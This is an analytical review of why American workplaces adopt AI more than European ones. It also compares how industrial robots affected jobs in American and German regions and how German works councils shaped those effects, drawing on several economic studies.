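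American employers support AI use more than French and Italian employers do. In the United States, 42% of employees received both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. About 70% of French and Italian employees received no support of any kind, compared with 44% of American employees.

When Bick and colleagues added encouragement, their decomposition explained more than 95% of the gap with the United States in five of the six European countries and 67% in Britain. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap. This overlaps with the 55% accounted for by the mix of workers and firms, so the two figures cannot be added.

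These shares are very high, but they are hard to interpret because encouragement is so closely tied to use. An employer may start encouraging AI use after noticing that staff already use it, and workers who use AI may be more likely to notice or remember a manager's support. Either would make encouragement appear to increase AI use more than it does.

Use outside work is another reason for caution. Demirer points out that 61% of Americans in the survey used generative AI outside their jobs, compared with 43% to 55% of Europeans. Employers and unions have little say over what people do at home, so part of the American lead probably comes from something broader, such as greater awareness of the technology. But the gap is proportionally larger at work. The American rate is 18% to 68% higher than the European rates at work and 11% to 41% higher outside work, so the workplace may matter too.

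### Management practices and labor institutions

Bick and colleagues point to management to explain why American employers encourage AI more. Across nine countries with suitable data, the share of firms using AI for production was strongly correlated (0.83) with national scores in the World Management Survey, which rates manufacturing firms from interviews with their managers. Within Britain, 2% of firms in the lowest-scoring tenth for management used AI in 2023, compared with 20% in the top tenth.

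In their own survey, Bick and colleagues measured management by asking workers how far they agreed that rewards at their workplace depended on individual performance, that promotions depended on performance rather than length of service, and that someone took action when a colleague consistently performed poorly. A management score one standard deviation higher was associated with AI use 9.6 points higher. The score no longer predicted use after they accounted for encouragement, tools and training, which suggests that firms with performance-based management use more AI because they promote it.

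All three statements concern matters that labor institutions regulate, so the management explanation may not compete with one based on those institutions. An industry agreement that sets pay by job and qualification leaves less room for individual rewards. Unions often defend promotion by seniority. Strict dismissal law gives managers fewer ways to deal with poor performers. A low score could therefore reflect strong unions and strict laws as much as weak managers, and institutions could reduce AI use through their effect on management.

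This chain from labor law to management to encouragement is an inference. Bick and colleagues did not include labor institutions in their analysis. The economist Raffaella Sadun, who helped to build the World Management Survey, suggested two possible explanations in her comments on the paper but did not choose between them (Sadun (2026), in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*). European employers might encourage AI less because that is a sensible response to their labor markets, regulations and workers' skills, or because of problems inside firms, such as poor information, too little experimentation or resistance from experts whose knowledge AI makes less valuable.

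Earlier research cited by Bick and colleagues found that American-owned plants in Europe scored higher on management and got more out of computers than other plants there. The American-owned plants operate under European labor law, so the law does not prevent American-style management. However, the research is about older technology than AI, and multinationals can choose where they invest and whom they hire.

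Labor institutions also don't explain AI use in Britain and Sweden well. British workers use AI less than similar Americans despite Britain's liberal labor market, while Swedish workers use it about as much as similar Americans despite strict dismissal law and strong unions.

The American lead appears only in workplaces with more than ten employees, which offers some support for the institutional view. German firms with ten or fewer employees are exempt from most of the country's dismissal law and rarely have works councils, so labor institutions should make the least difference in those firms. But very small firms in any country also have little formal management, so a purely managerial explanation would predict the same pattern. A better test would compare similar German firms with and without an industry agreement or works council, which is possible because these institutions cover only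 part of the workforce.

### Dismissal rules, skills and age

More direct evidence on labor law comes from within the EU. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used Eurostat's firm survey to study 24 industries in 15 countries from 2021 to 2025. Dismissal law is largely the same for every industry in a country, so they compared its effect across industries. If strict rules discourage AI use, the effect should be largest where firms hire and dismiss people often.

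Cette and colleagues found that strict hiring and firing rules were associated with lower AI use in industries with high staff turnover. They suggest that these rules make it more expensive to reorganize a workforce around AI, and riskier to invest while the returns are uncertain. They also note that job protection could instead increase AI use by encouraging firms to train their staff.

The result is consistent with Traverso and colleagues' finding that robots spread more slowly under strict dismissal law. It comes from comparing industries, so it cannot show how much dismissal law lowers a country's total AI use. The study also excludes the United States, so it does not measure how much of the American lead comes from easier dismissal.

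AI use was also lower where rules on digital markets were heavy and where regulation limited competition among important suppliers, such as energy and communications companies. Demirer adds that European firms' use of information technology fell by 20% relative to American firms' after the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect, and that most AI product features reach Europe late because of regulation. Britain kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Data rules might therefore help explain why its AI use resembles its neighbors' despite its more liberal labor market, although no one has tested this.

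By contrast, firms used more AI in industries that had invested in computer training and in organizational capital, such as managerial know-how. Fewer firms used AI where many reported that they lacked data or expertise, or that AI did not fit their existing processes. This association grew stronger between 2021 and 2025, while the association with worries about cost, privacy and legal uncertainty weakened. The weaker association with cost would be expected if generative AI is cheap to try but harder to use well.

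Aging countries installed more robots, but Cette and colleagues found that AI use was highest where many employees were between 25 and 49, and lower where more were under 25 or over 50. The pattern was weaker in industries where AI can help with many tasks. Germany's aging workforce may therefore be a slight disadvantage in adopting AI.

### Employees' say in decisions

The theory of coordinated economies implies that they have an advantage with AI if the gains come from many small improvements by employees who know the work. In that case, people with more influence over how their workplace operates should use AI more.

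Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, studied AI use through face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them held in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% of workers used AI at work, ranging from less than 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Use rose from 1.5% in the fifth of occupations least exposed to generative AI to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Many people in exposed occupations still did not use it, and Henseke examined how they differed from those who did.

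One factor was employees' say in decisions. Henseke measured it by asking whether managers consulted employees before setting objectives, and whether employees helped to improve work processes, could influence important decisions about their work, and could apply their own ideas. Exposure raised AI use more among employees with more say. For workers in general, a rise of one standard deviation in exposure went with an increase of 5 to 10 percentage points in the likelihood of using AI, depending on the controls. For employees whose say was one standard deviation above average, the increase was 1.6 points larger, a modest but not trivial difference.

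The analysis compared workers in the same occupation and accounted for education, training and the content of their jobs. Influence over how the organization worked mattered, but control over the order, method and speed of one's own tasks made no separate difference. Similarly, Belloc and colleagues found more robots where employee representatives had real influence over working time and training.

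Henseke's questions cover the individual's own influence, though, not works councils or unions. A senior engineer with an open-minded boss would score highly even in a firm with neither. Managers may also listen more to employees who like to try new tools.

Differences between countries do not follow the same pattern. Exposure did not lead to significantly more AI use in countries where employees had more say on average (the correlation was 0.19 after adjusting for how many workers used computers most of the time). With only 35 countries, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Still, the result offers little support for the idea that national systems of worker participation explain why some countries use AI more than others.

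Computer use was by far the strongest predictor, with a correlation of 0.88. After accounting for computer use, exposure more readily led to use in countries where more workers had received training in the past year (a correlation of 0.49) and in countries with more jobs that involve problem-solving and other abstract tasks (0.41). Output per worker made no difference.

Henseke's data cover training on any subject, whether the employer or the worker paid for it. Bick and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from training specifically in AI after accounting for encouragement and tools. Both results fit Henseke's explanation that workers in countries with regular training are used to learning new tools, whether or not anyone has taught them about AI.

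## What robots did to jobs in American and German regions

Most evidence on AI and jobs covers only a few years, but economists can follow the effects of industrial robots over two decades. The two studies easiest to compare are *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), on the United States, and *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), on Germany. In American regions, more robots led to fewer jobs and lower wages. Factories in German regions also lost jobs, but other employers there added about as many.

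Dauth and colleagues followed the American method, so differences in statistical technique are unlikely to explain the contrast. They think labor institutions explain part of it. Germany also differs from the United States in what it makes, how much it exports and how many robots it already had, so these factors need checking too.

### Measuring robot exposure

Neither study could count the robots in each region, because the International Federation of Robotics publishes figures only by country and industry. Both therefore estimate a region's robots from the industries it started with. Robot exposure is the rise in robots per thousand workers that a region's initial mix of industries would predict:

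**Robot exposure = sum over all industries of (the industry's initial share of the region's jobs × the national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)**

In a hypothetical region, 15% of workers make cars and 85% make food. Nationally, car making added 20 robots per thousand workers and food making added 2. The region's exposure is 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 2 = 4.7 robots per thousand workers. In a second region, where 5% of workers make cars and 95% make food, exposure is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9.

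Suppose that the share of people with a job fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the first region than in the second. The regions differ in exposure by 1.8 robots per thousand workers, so each additional robot per thousand workers is associated with a further fall of 0.5 percentage points. The real studies make this comparison across hundreds of regions and account for differences in workers' age and education, the size of the manufacturing sector and competition from imports. The American version also subtracts the robots that an industry would have added simply by growing, but this adjustment makes little difference.

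The formula assumes that factories in the same industry add robots at the same rate everywhere, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Acemoglu and Restrepo could check this assumption only indirectly. They found that more exposed regions had more companies that install and program robots.

### Robots abroad as an instrument

A link between exposure to robots and job losses does not prove that robots caused the losses. If American car workers won a large pay rise, for example, car makers might respond by buying robots and moving work abroad. Car-making regions would then lose jobs even if the robots themselves eliminated none.

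Acemoglu and Restrepo dealt with this by using an instrument, a variable that predicts robot adoption but should not affect American jobs in any other way. They used the growth of robots in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. If welding robots improve, car makers in both Sweden and Michigan will buy more of them, but a pay dispute in Michigan gives Swedish firms no reason to do so. They first predicted each American region's exposure from European robot growth, then related changes in jobs and wages to the predicted exposure alone.

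Acemoglu and Restrepo left Germany out of their instrument because it was so far ahead in adopting robots that its experience might have little relevance to American industry. To study Germany, Dauth and colleagues used robot growth in seven other European countries as their instrument.

The method fails if something else affected the same industries in the United States and Europe at the same time. Accounting for Chinese imports, one possible confounder, hardly changed the American results, and within manufacturing, the industries that added the most robots tended to face less Chinese competition. American regions exposed to robots had also followed the same trends in jobs and wages as other regions from 1970 to 1990, before robots spread widely.

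The instrument also limits what these studies can show about institutions. It excludes robots that firms bought because of conditions at home, such as the hold-up problem between an American car maker and its union. The estimates therefore describe what happened to workers as robots improved, but leave out any jobs lost because labor relations in one country pushed its firms to automate.

### Job losses in American regions

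Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, using data from 1990 to 2007. Relative to other zones, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio (the share of its people with a private-sector job) by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77%.

This amounts to about six jobs lost per robot. One robot per thousand workers is roughly 0.6 robots per thousand people, and a fall of 0.39 percentage points is 3.9 jobs per thousand people.

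These figures come from comparing regions, so they miss benefits that reach the whole country. When a plant in Michigan installs robots, car buyers in Florida may pay less and shareholders elsewhere may earn more, and their extra spending supports other jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated these gains with a model of trade between regions. They assumed, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and that using robots cuts costs by 30%.

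Including these gains makes the losses smaller. Nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment-to-population ratio by about 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by about 0.42%. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so it lost around 400,000 jobs. The national figures depend on the model's assumptions, so Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about them than about the local ones.

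Most of the local job losses were outside factories. In a related estimate, a zone's employment ratio fell by 0.45 points, and manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 points of that drop. Construction, shops and personal services accounted for the rest, because people who lost jobs or pay had less to spend nearby. About three-quarters of the additional people without work were no longer looking for a job, and more people claimed retirement and disability benefits.

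The losses were largest in blue-collar jobs such as welding and assembly, and wages fell mainly among people with low and middle earnings. No education group clearly gained, not even people with postgraduate degrees. Acemoglu and Restrepo found this surprising because other technologies have often helped highly educated workers.

### Losses and gains in German regions

Dauth and colleagues studied 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014. Exposure to robots rose by an average of 4.6 robots per thousand workers, and by much more around the car plants of Wolfsburg, Ingolstadt and Dingolfing. Each additional robot was associated with a loss of about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and a gain of about 2 jobs in the rest of the local economy.

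The table compares the two countries using local estimates, since Dauth and colleagues did not calculate a national effect. The American figure for manufacturing is the total of six multiplied by manufacturing's share of the local loss, just over a third, and the figure for other jobs is the remainder.

| | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs per additional robot | About −2 | −1.7 |
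| Other jobs per additional robot | About −4 | +2.0 |
| All jobs per additional robot | About −6 | +0.3 |
| Wages, per additional robot per thousand workers | −0.77% | −0.04% (not distinguishable from zero) |

The German figures for each sector are uncertain. Regions with similar industries tend to prosper or suffer together, so the 402 regions provide less information than 402 independent ones would. When Dauth and colleagues allowed for this, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain in other sectors was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Acemoglu and Restrepo made a similar correction, and it did not systematically weaken their results.

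The estimate for total German employment is more informative, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of about 0.3% of jobs to a gain of about 0.4% for each additional robot per thousand workers. The American loss was about 1%, so the difference in total employment between the two countries is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the size of each component of the German total is unclear.

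Germany did better than the United States mainly outside manufacturing. Labor institutions don't easily explain this, because dismissal rules and works councils mostly affect the plants that install robots. They could still have an indirect effect, since workers who keep their jobs also keep spending at local businesses. That might explain why consumer services, such as restaurants and hairdressers, held steady in exposed German regions but shrank in exposed American ones.

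Local spending cannot explain the German job growth outside manufacturing, though, because almost 90% of it was in business services, such as computing, cleaning and security, which firms buy from other firms. Dauth and colleagues suggest that some of this growth may reflect outsourcing. If a car maker hands its cleaning to a contractor, the change is recorded as a lost manufacturing job and a new service job, even if the same person does the work. Both the loss and the gain would then look larger than they were.

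Industry-wide wage agreements don't easily explain the contrast either. By keeping pay from falling, they should have made German job losses larger. Either robots reduced the demand for labor less in Germany or something else offset the effect of rigid pay.

### Incumbent workers and entrants

Dauth and colleagues used German social security records to follow individuals, which was not possible in the American study. They divided the decline in manufacturing employment by where people had been in 1994. Each number in the table is the change in 2014 employment for one more robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of the region's manufacturing employment in 1994.

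| Manufacturing workers in 2014 | Change |
|---|---|
| Incumbents still at the same plant | +0.17 |
| Incumbents who had moved to another manufacturing plant | −0.25 |
| Entrants who started work after 1994 | −0.25 |
| People who had worked in another sector in 1994 | −0.05 |
| People who had worked in another region in 1994 | 0.00 |
| People who had been out of work in 1994 | −0.09 |
| Total | −0.47 |

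In German regions with more robots, existing manufacturing workers were more likely to stay at their plant but less likely to move to another factory. Overall, slightly fewer of them remained in manufacturing. More than 80% of the decline in manufacturing jobs came from reduced hiring, mostly of people new to the labor market.

Three-quarters of the additional incumbents who stayed at their plant did so by changing occupation. The new occupations tended to pay more and involve less routine work. Dauth and colleagues argue that high dismissal costs gave firms a reason to keep people whose tasks robots had taken over, and that higher productivity created other tasks for them in the same plants.

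The same study also followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers for twenty years. A worker at the upper quartile of exposure, in an industry that added 26 robots per thousand workers, spent 171 more days at the original plant than a worker at the lower quartile, in an industry that added 5.5. Their total days in work and total earnings hardly differed.

Dauth and colleagues say that workers who stayed at their original plant shared in the benefits of automation through longer employment and higher wages. The evidence for longer employment is stronger. The more exposed worker spent 171 more days at the original plant, or 47% of a year, and earned more there by about 43% of a year's initial pay. The extra time is enough to explain the extra earnings without any rise in daily pay.

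Some workers also had losses that the averages don't show. Machine operators in more exposed industries lost about 41% of a year's initial pay over the two decades, for the same gap in exposure. The sample covers people aged 22 to 44 who had been in their jobs for at least two years, so it leaves out older workers and those with the weakest ties to an employer.

Entrants found fewer openings in factories but more in services. The estimated gain in services was larger than the loss in manufacturing, so robots appear to have affected which sector young people worked in more than whether they had jobs. Young people in exposed regions also became more likely to attend university and less likely to complete an apprenticeship. Dauth and colleagues think entrants might have benefited in the long run, but they tracked the earnings of incumbents, not entrants.

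Evidence from individual plants does not fit this account well. In *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, Deng, Müller and colleagues (2023) followed German manufacturing plants before and after they first installed robots. The plants grew, and the share of young workers rose because the plants hired more of them. Employment did not fall in any age group or occupation, although turnover among low-skilled workers rose sharply.

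Both results could be true. A plant with new robots may expand and hire young people, while rivals without robots lose orders and stop hiring. A regional study combines both kinds of plants, and Deng and colleagues suggest this could explain the difference. The studies also cover different adopters, since Deng and colleagues looked at plants buying their first robots, whereas much of the regional exposure comes from car plants adding to large existing stocks.

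If rivals without robots were the firms that cut hiring, the usual explanation based on job protection needs revising. Under that explanation, openings disappear because firms that automate must keep their existing staff, whereas these rivals had no staff to reassign from automated tasks. Dauth and colleagues cannot tell whether the cuts came from such firms, because their records do not show which plants bought robots.

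### Regions with more and fewer union members

Labor institutions vary within Germany, so Dauth and colleagues also compared regions where an above-median share of workers belonged to a union in 1993 with the rest. They treat membership as a rough measure of several things that strengthen incumbent workers, including bargaining power and active works councils. The table shows the change in manufacturing employment for one more robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of its 1994 level. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, and a rough margin of error is twice that in either direction.

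| Effect on manufacturing employment | More union members | Fewer union members |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents at the same plant | +0.26 (0.12) | +0.13 (0.08) |
| Entrants | −0.13 (0.14) | −0.42 (0.26) |
| Total | −0.26 (0.28) | −0.75 (0.54) |

The estimated loss was almost three times as large where fewer workers belonged to unions, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Neither total is distinguishable from zero, and their margins of error overlap almost completely. The totals differ by 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.6 if the two estimates are independent. The estimates therefore do not establish Dauth and colleagues' conclusion that displacement was concentrated in regions with weaker protection.

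Dauth and colleagues report similar totals of −0.22 and −0.70 from a simpler calculation without the instrument, again with wide standard errors. An earlier version of their study used votes for the Social Democrats in the 1980s instead of union membership and reached similar conclusions. These checks make it less likely that the pattern depends on one choice of measure, but they add little independent evidence because they cover the same regions and robots. Regions with many union members may also differ in other ways, such as firm size.

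In the estimates, German regions with more union members kept more incumbents and also lost fewer entrants. If strong unions protected incumbents at the expense of the young, those regions should have lost more entrants, so the estimates would not support that claim even if they were exact. Dismissal law may still have shifted the burden onto entrants nationwide, but comparing German regions cannot test this because the law is the same in all of them.

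### Cars and exports

The main alternative to the institutional explanation is the success of German car makers. Dauth and colleagues separated robots in car making from those in other industries and found that both reduced manufacturing employment by a similar percentage. But one more car-industry robot per thousand workers raised employment outside manufacturing by 0.71%, compared with 0.07% for robots in other industries. These estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference, but they suggest that almost all of the job gains that offset Germany's manufacturing losses came from robots in the car industry.

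Exports could explain this, because the productivity effect is larger when lower costs raise sales more. A car maker that sells worldwide has more room to expand than a firm whose customers are all nearby, and it will buy more computing, logistics and other services as it grows. Dauth and colleagues accounted for German trade with China and Eastern Europe, but this does not rule out the explanation, because cheaper production may have allowed car makers to export more.

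Car making alone does not explain the contrast between the two countries, however. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots in the American car industry reduced local employment by about as much as robots in other industries did. The relevant difference must therefore lie between German and American car makers. It could be in their products and markets, or in how they train and manage their workers. Large plants, such as car factories, are also especially likely to have works councils, so it is hard to separate the effects of exports from those of institutions.

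### The number of robots

Another possibility is that the effect of robots changes as a country installs more of them. Sequeira, Garrido and Santos (2020), in *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages*, reanalyzed American commuting zones over the same years, 1990 to 2007. They found that the effect on employment turned positive once robot use passed a certain level, as productivity gains and new jobs elsewhere outweighed displacement. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, which may explain why the effects differed between the two countries.

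One of Acemoglu and Restrepo's checks is compatible with a weaker version of this idea. When they left out the 1% of zones with the highest exposure, such as Detroit, the estimated loss per robot grew from 0.45 to 0.57 percentage points. Each robot may therefore have done less harm in the places that had the most robots. But the two estimates are within each other's margin of error, and even a smaller effect would still be a loss. German regions with many robots are also mostly car-making regions, so it is no easier to separate the effect of robot numbers from that of exports than it is to separate the effect of institutions.

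### Different years

Some of the contrast arises because the German study ends seven years later than the main American one, so it includes the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their period to 2014, the employment loss from one more robot per thousand workers fell from 0.39 percentage points to 0.25 (about four jobs per robot), while the wage loss grew from 0.77% to 1.13%. They suggest that lower pay may have brought back some of the lost jobs.

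Germany looks no more like the United States when the German study ends in 2007 instead. For these years, Dauth and colleagues estimate that each additional robot per thousand workers reduced manufacturing employment by only 0.13%, compared with 0.47% for the full period, while employment outside manufacturing still grew. Total employment rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Timing therefore affects the size of the gap between the countries but does not explain why robots reduced total employment in the United States and not in Germany.

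The estimated loss of manufacturing jobs in Germany was larger after 2007 than before, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm that the loss grew. If it did, German dismissal law and works councils cannot by themselves explain why, because both were in place throughout. More capable robots might explain it, as might the decline in the coverage of collective agreements, but the estimates are also too imprecise to tell which.

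### Evidence from other countries

If German institutions prevented a loss of jobs, countries without them should generally have lost more. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across many countries to measure the effects of robots. According to Dauth and colleagues, the study found that robots raised productivity and had no effect on total employment. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, it also found higher wages but fewer jobs for low-skilled workers.

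On this evidence, the German total looks normal and the American loss is the exception. That weakens the case that something specific to Germany explains the difference. Institutions that rich countries share could still matter, since most of these countries have stronger job protection than the United States. The comparison is also imperfect because a study of the industries that use robots would largely miss local shops, construction and services, where most of the American losses occurred.

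Japan should be a useful test because its large firms offer long-term jobs and it has about as many robots per manufacturing worker as Germany. In an early draft, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2019) studied roughly 300 Japanese commuting zones, using German robot adoption as their instrument. Employment fell in areas more exposed to articulated robots, which have jointed arms and can replace people in many manual tasks. This resembles the American result more than the German one.

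But the finding is preliminary. In the published version, the same economists used falling robot prices instead and found that cheaper robots raised employment. Because the result for Japan depends on the method, it cannot show whether job security prevents robots from reducing employment.

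## How works councils changed the effects of robots

Economists can test the effects of labor institutions more closely with works councils than by comparing German regions, because some plants have a works council and others in the same industry do not. They can follow workers in both kinds of plant after the plant installs its first robots.

### Forming a works council

Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) lets employees elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees who can vote, provided that three of them can stand for election. Employees don't need the employer's consent, but many workplaces have no council because nobody has started the process. Three employees or a union can call a meeting to choose the people who will run the election, and if the meeting fails to choose them, a labor court can appoint them.

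All employees aged 16 or over, including apprentices but not senior managers, can vote in works council elections, which normally take place every four years. A workplace with 300 employees elects nine members. In companies with 200 or more employees, at least one member works full-time for the council on regular pay, according to the University of Bonn's *Works councils* (2025). *Collective Bargaining and Works Councils* (Hohendanner and Kohaut, 2025) reports that about 41% of employees in western Germany and 37% in eastern Germany had a works council or its public-sector equivalent in 2024, after a slow decline.

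A council represents both union members and non-members. Where collective agreements normally set pay, a council can make agreements on pay only if the collective agreements allow it. On other decisions, its rights range from being heard to something close to a veto.

| Decision | The council's right | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Buying machinery | Information and consultation | The employer decides |
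| Working hours, monitoring devices, bonus rates, safety arrangements | Joint decision | A conciliation committee decides |
| Retraining people whose skills no longer fit their changed jobs | Joint decision | A conciliation committee decides |
| Hiring, transfers and pay grades (companies with more than 20 voting employees) | Consent, which it can refuse only on certain grounds | A labor court decides |
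| Dismissal | A hearing, and objection on certain grounds | The employer can dismiss, and the employee can sue |

The conciliation committee has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. On the matters in the table, its ruling replaces an agreement.

### One robot purchase from plan to installation

Suppose a company with 300 employees at one plant wants robots to load its metal presses, a job that twenty people now do. Management has to tell the works council about the planned equipment and consult it early enough for its suggestions to influence the plans. The council might propose moving some of the loaders into maintenance. Management can reject proposals for protecting jobs, but in a plant of this size it must give its reasons in writing. The council cannot stop the purchase.

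The council gains more influence if the robots bring a major change to the plant that could seriously harm a large part of the workforce. The council and the company might dispute whether putting twenty of 300 jobs at stake meets this condition. If it does, they have to negotiate over the change itself, and a conciliation committee can mediate but not impose a result. They also negotiate a social compensation plan, which covers losses such as lower pay or moving costs. The committee can impose this plan, as long as it does not put an unreasonable burden on the company. A company that skips the negotiation over the change owes compensation to anyone it then dismisses.

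The council's strongest rights apply once the robots are ready to run. If the robots are profitable only with an extra evening shift, management needs the council to agree to the new hours. Management also needs its agreement if the robots' software monitors how quickly each operator clears a fault. The company could therefore own robots that it cannot yet use as planned. The council can accept the evening shift in return for a promise not to dismiss the loaders, even though it has no legal right to that promise.

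Management must then decide what happens to the twenty loaders. If their skills no longer suit their changed jobs, the council has a joint say in their retraining. The council also has a week to refuse consent to a transfer or a lower pay grade, for example because the change harms the employee without an operational reason. The company can ask a labor court to overrule the refusal, and it can make an urgent transfer provisionally while it waits.

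A company must hear the council before dismissing someone, or the notice is void. The council can object within a week if the person could do another job in the company, with reasonable retraining if necessary. The company may dismiss the person anyway, but if the employee then sues, it usually has to keep them in work on the same terms until the case ends, unless a court releases it from this duty. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) calls this a veto that only a court can overrule. That describes the rules on transfers better than those on dismissals, which the council can make slower and more expensive but cannot forbid.

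### Comparing workers in 718 plants

Findeisen and colleagues examined whether these rights changed how robots affected workers. They used a 2019 survey that asked German plants about their robots in each year from 2014 to 2018, and linked it to the social security records of the plants' employees. They studied plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. These plants had between three and four robots on average in 2018, compared with 44 in plants that already had robots in 2014.

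The main sample contains 17,721 production workers aged 25 to 60 in 718 plants. All had worked at their plant for at least two years before the robots arrived. Findeisen and colleagues paired each worker in a plant that adopted robots with a worker of the same sex, broad occupation and industry in a plant that never had any. The two workers had similar wages and experience, and their plants were similar in size and pay level. Either both plants had a works council or neither did.

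The method is called a triple difference because it makes three comparisons. It follows workers over time, compares those in plants with and without new robots, and then compares the result between plants with and without a council:

**Council's effect = effect of robots in plants with a council − effect of robots in plants without one**

The table shows how this works with invented numbers.

| Workers still at their plant after three years | New robots | No robots | Effect of robots |
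|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with a council | 92% | 88% | +4 points |
| Plants without a council | 85% | 85% | 0 points |

The council's effect in this example is 4 points. Simply comparing the two groups with new robots would give 7 points, because workers here stay longer in plants with a council even if no robots arrive. In real German plants, too, fewer workers leave when there is a council, as Hirsch, Schank and Schnabel found in *Works Councils and Separations* (2010). The triple difference removes this general gap and keeps only the part connected with robots.

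### Jobs and pay

About 12% of production workers had left their original plant after three years. In plants with a works council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay if the plant had adopted robots. Robots did not increase retention in plants without a council.

Many people who leave a plant find work elsewhere, so the effect on employment was smaller. After three years, robots had reduced the share of workers with any job by about 1 percentage point in plants without a council but had not changed it in plants with one. These figures count anyone who worked at least one day in a year as employed, so they miss people who spent several months out of work.

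Workers aged 55 and over benefited most from works councils. In plants without a council, robots made these workers about 3 percentage points less likely to have a job three years later. Having a council raised their employment by about 2 percentage points. Councils helped younger and older workers stay at their plants to a similar degree, but younger workers who left usually found another job.

Councils had no effect on average pay during automation. But among workers who stayed at their plant and did routine manual work, pay was about 3.5% higher with a council. The gap arose because pay fell in plants without a council and stayed roughly level in plants with one. A typical worker in this group earned about €95 per calendar day, so the difference comes to roughly €1,200 a year. A likely reason is that councils have power over pay grades, and a company that moves a machine operator to a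 simpler job would often want to put that person in a lower grade. In a later article with the same main title, Findeisen and colleagues add that councils limited earnings gains among employees outside production, which kept automation from widening inequality.

The protection depended heavily on the local labor market. Findeisen and colleagues compared the numbers of vacancies and job seekers in the occupations each plant employed. Councils clearly raised retention only in the quarter of plants where workers were easiest to replace. The effect was weaker when they divided plants at the median instead.

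A works council changes little when replacement workers are scarce, because the company has its own reasons to keep people who know the plant. The council's rights matter more when replacements are plentiful, because the company's interests then diverge from those of its staff. The aging that encourages firms to buy robots also makes replacements harder to find, so it could make councils less important for protecting workers.

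### Robots, training and productivity

Findeisen and colleagues also compared first-time robot adopters in the same industry with and without a council, accounting for size, age and the share of highly qualified staff. The table shows the differences. "During adoption" means the year the robots arrived and the year before. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Plants with a council compared with those without | Before adoption | During adoption | After adoption |
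|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff receiving training | +4.9 points | +14.5 points* | +7.0 points |
| Value added per worker | +12% | +16% | +30%* |
| New hires in the first half of the year | −3.4 | −7.2* | −3.7 |

Plants with a council had about as many robots per worker as plants without one, but the share of their robots that worked behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 68%. Findeisen and colleagues treat fenced robots as a sign of quality because they tend to be large, versatile and productive. However, a fence is only an indirect sign of quality. Fenced robots might also replace more labor, since robots without a fence are often designed to work alongside people.

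One possible explanation for the larger productivity gains is that works councils discourage so-so automation, in which machines replace people but save little. Suppose two robots would each replace one person, but one would save a company €50,000 over its lifetime and the other €300,000. If a council's resistance adds €60,000 in retraining or compensation costs for each robot, the company buys only the second. Excluding the least useful robots would raise the average gain from those the company buys.

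If this is what happens, plants with a council should buy robots less often. Findeisen and colleagues found no significant difference in adoption among roughly 12,000 plants. On average, 1.6% of plants adopted robots for the first time, and the rate was 0.4 percentage points lower in plants with a council, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The true effect could therefore be a large reduction or a modest increase. The result gives no evidence that councils block robots, but it is too imprecise to show whether they screen out so-so ones.

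The productivity evidence is also uncertain. The gap of 30% after adoption is statistically significant, and the earlier gap of 12% is not. The increase is no larger than the standard error of the earlier estimate, so these results do not establish that the gap grew. A direct test of the change could be more precise because it would follow the same plants, but Findeisen and colleagues do not report one.

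Training may also help explain the higher productivity and retention. Job security encourages workers to learn firm-specific skills, as Hall and Soskice argued, and the council has a say in retraining. The gap in training rose from about 5 points to 14.5 points during adoption and then shrank, which suggests a temporary effort connected with the robots. The rise is smaller when less and more skilled jobs are analyzed separately. Among people doing simple tasks, the gap was already 12 points before adoption and rose only to 15, although these estimates come from about 200 plant observations and have wide margins of error.

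### Incumbents and new hires

Plants that adopted robots and had a works council hired about seven fewer people in half a year than adopters without one. The average was 14 hires. Total employment did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study supports the claim that councils help existing staff keep their jobs while the plant hires fewer new people. *Technologisation*, ZEW's summary of the study, makes the broader claim that robots often bring job cuts and works councils prevent them.

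Some of this trade-off is arithmetic, because if a plant's workforce stays the same size, each worker who stays means one fewer job to fill. In a plant with 300 production workers, 4 percentage points higher retention means 12 fewer vacancies over three years, or two every six months. The hiring gap widened by about four people every six months, so retention may explain only part of it.

The law also gives councils ways to favor current workers. A council can require the company to advertise vacancies internally first. It can refuse consent to a hire that is likely to make an existing employee lose their job without good reason. Apprentices at the plant can vote in council elections, but people who might have joined later cannot.

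This matches the regional pattern that Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found, in which most of the decline in manufacturing jobs came from reduced hiring. Deng and colleagues found that plants hire more young people after installing robots, but this effect may be smaller in plants with a council. The hiring figures do not include the new employees' ages, however, so plants with a council may have hired fewer experienced workers from other firms rather than fewer entrants to the labor market.

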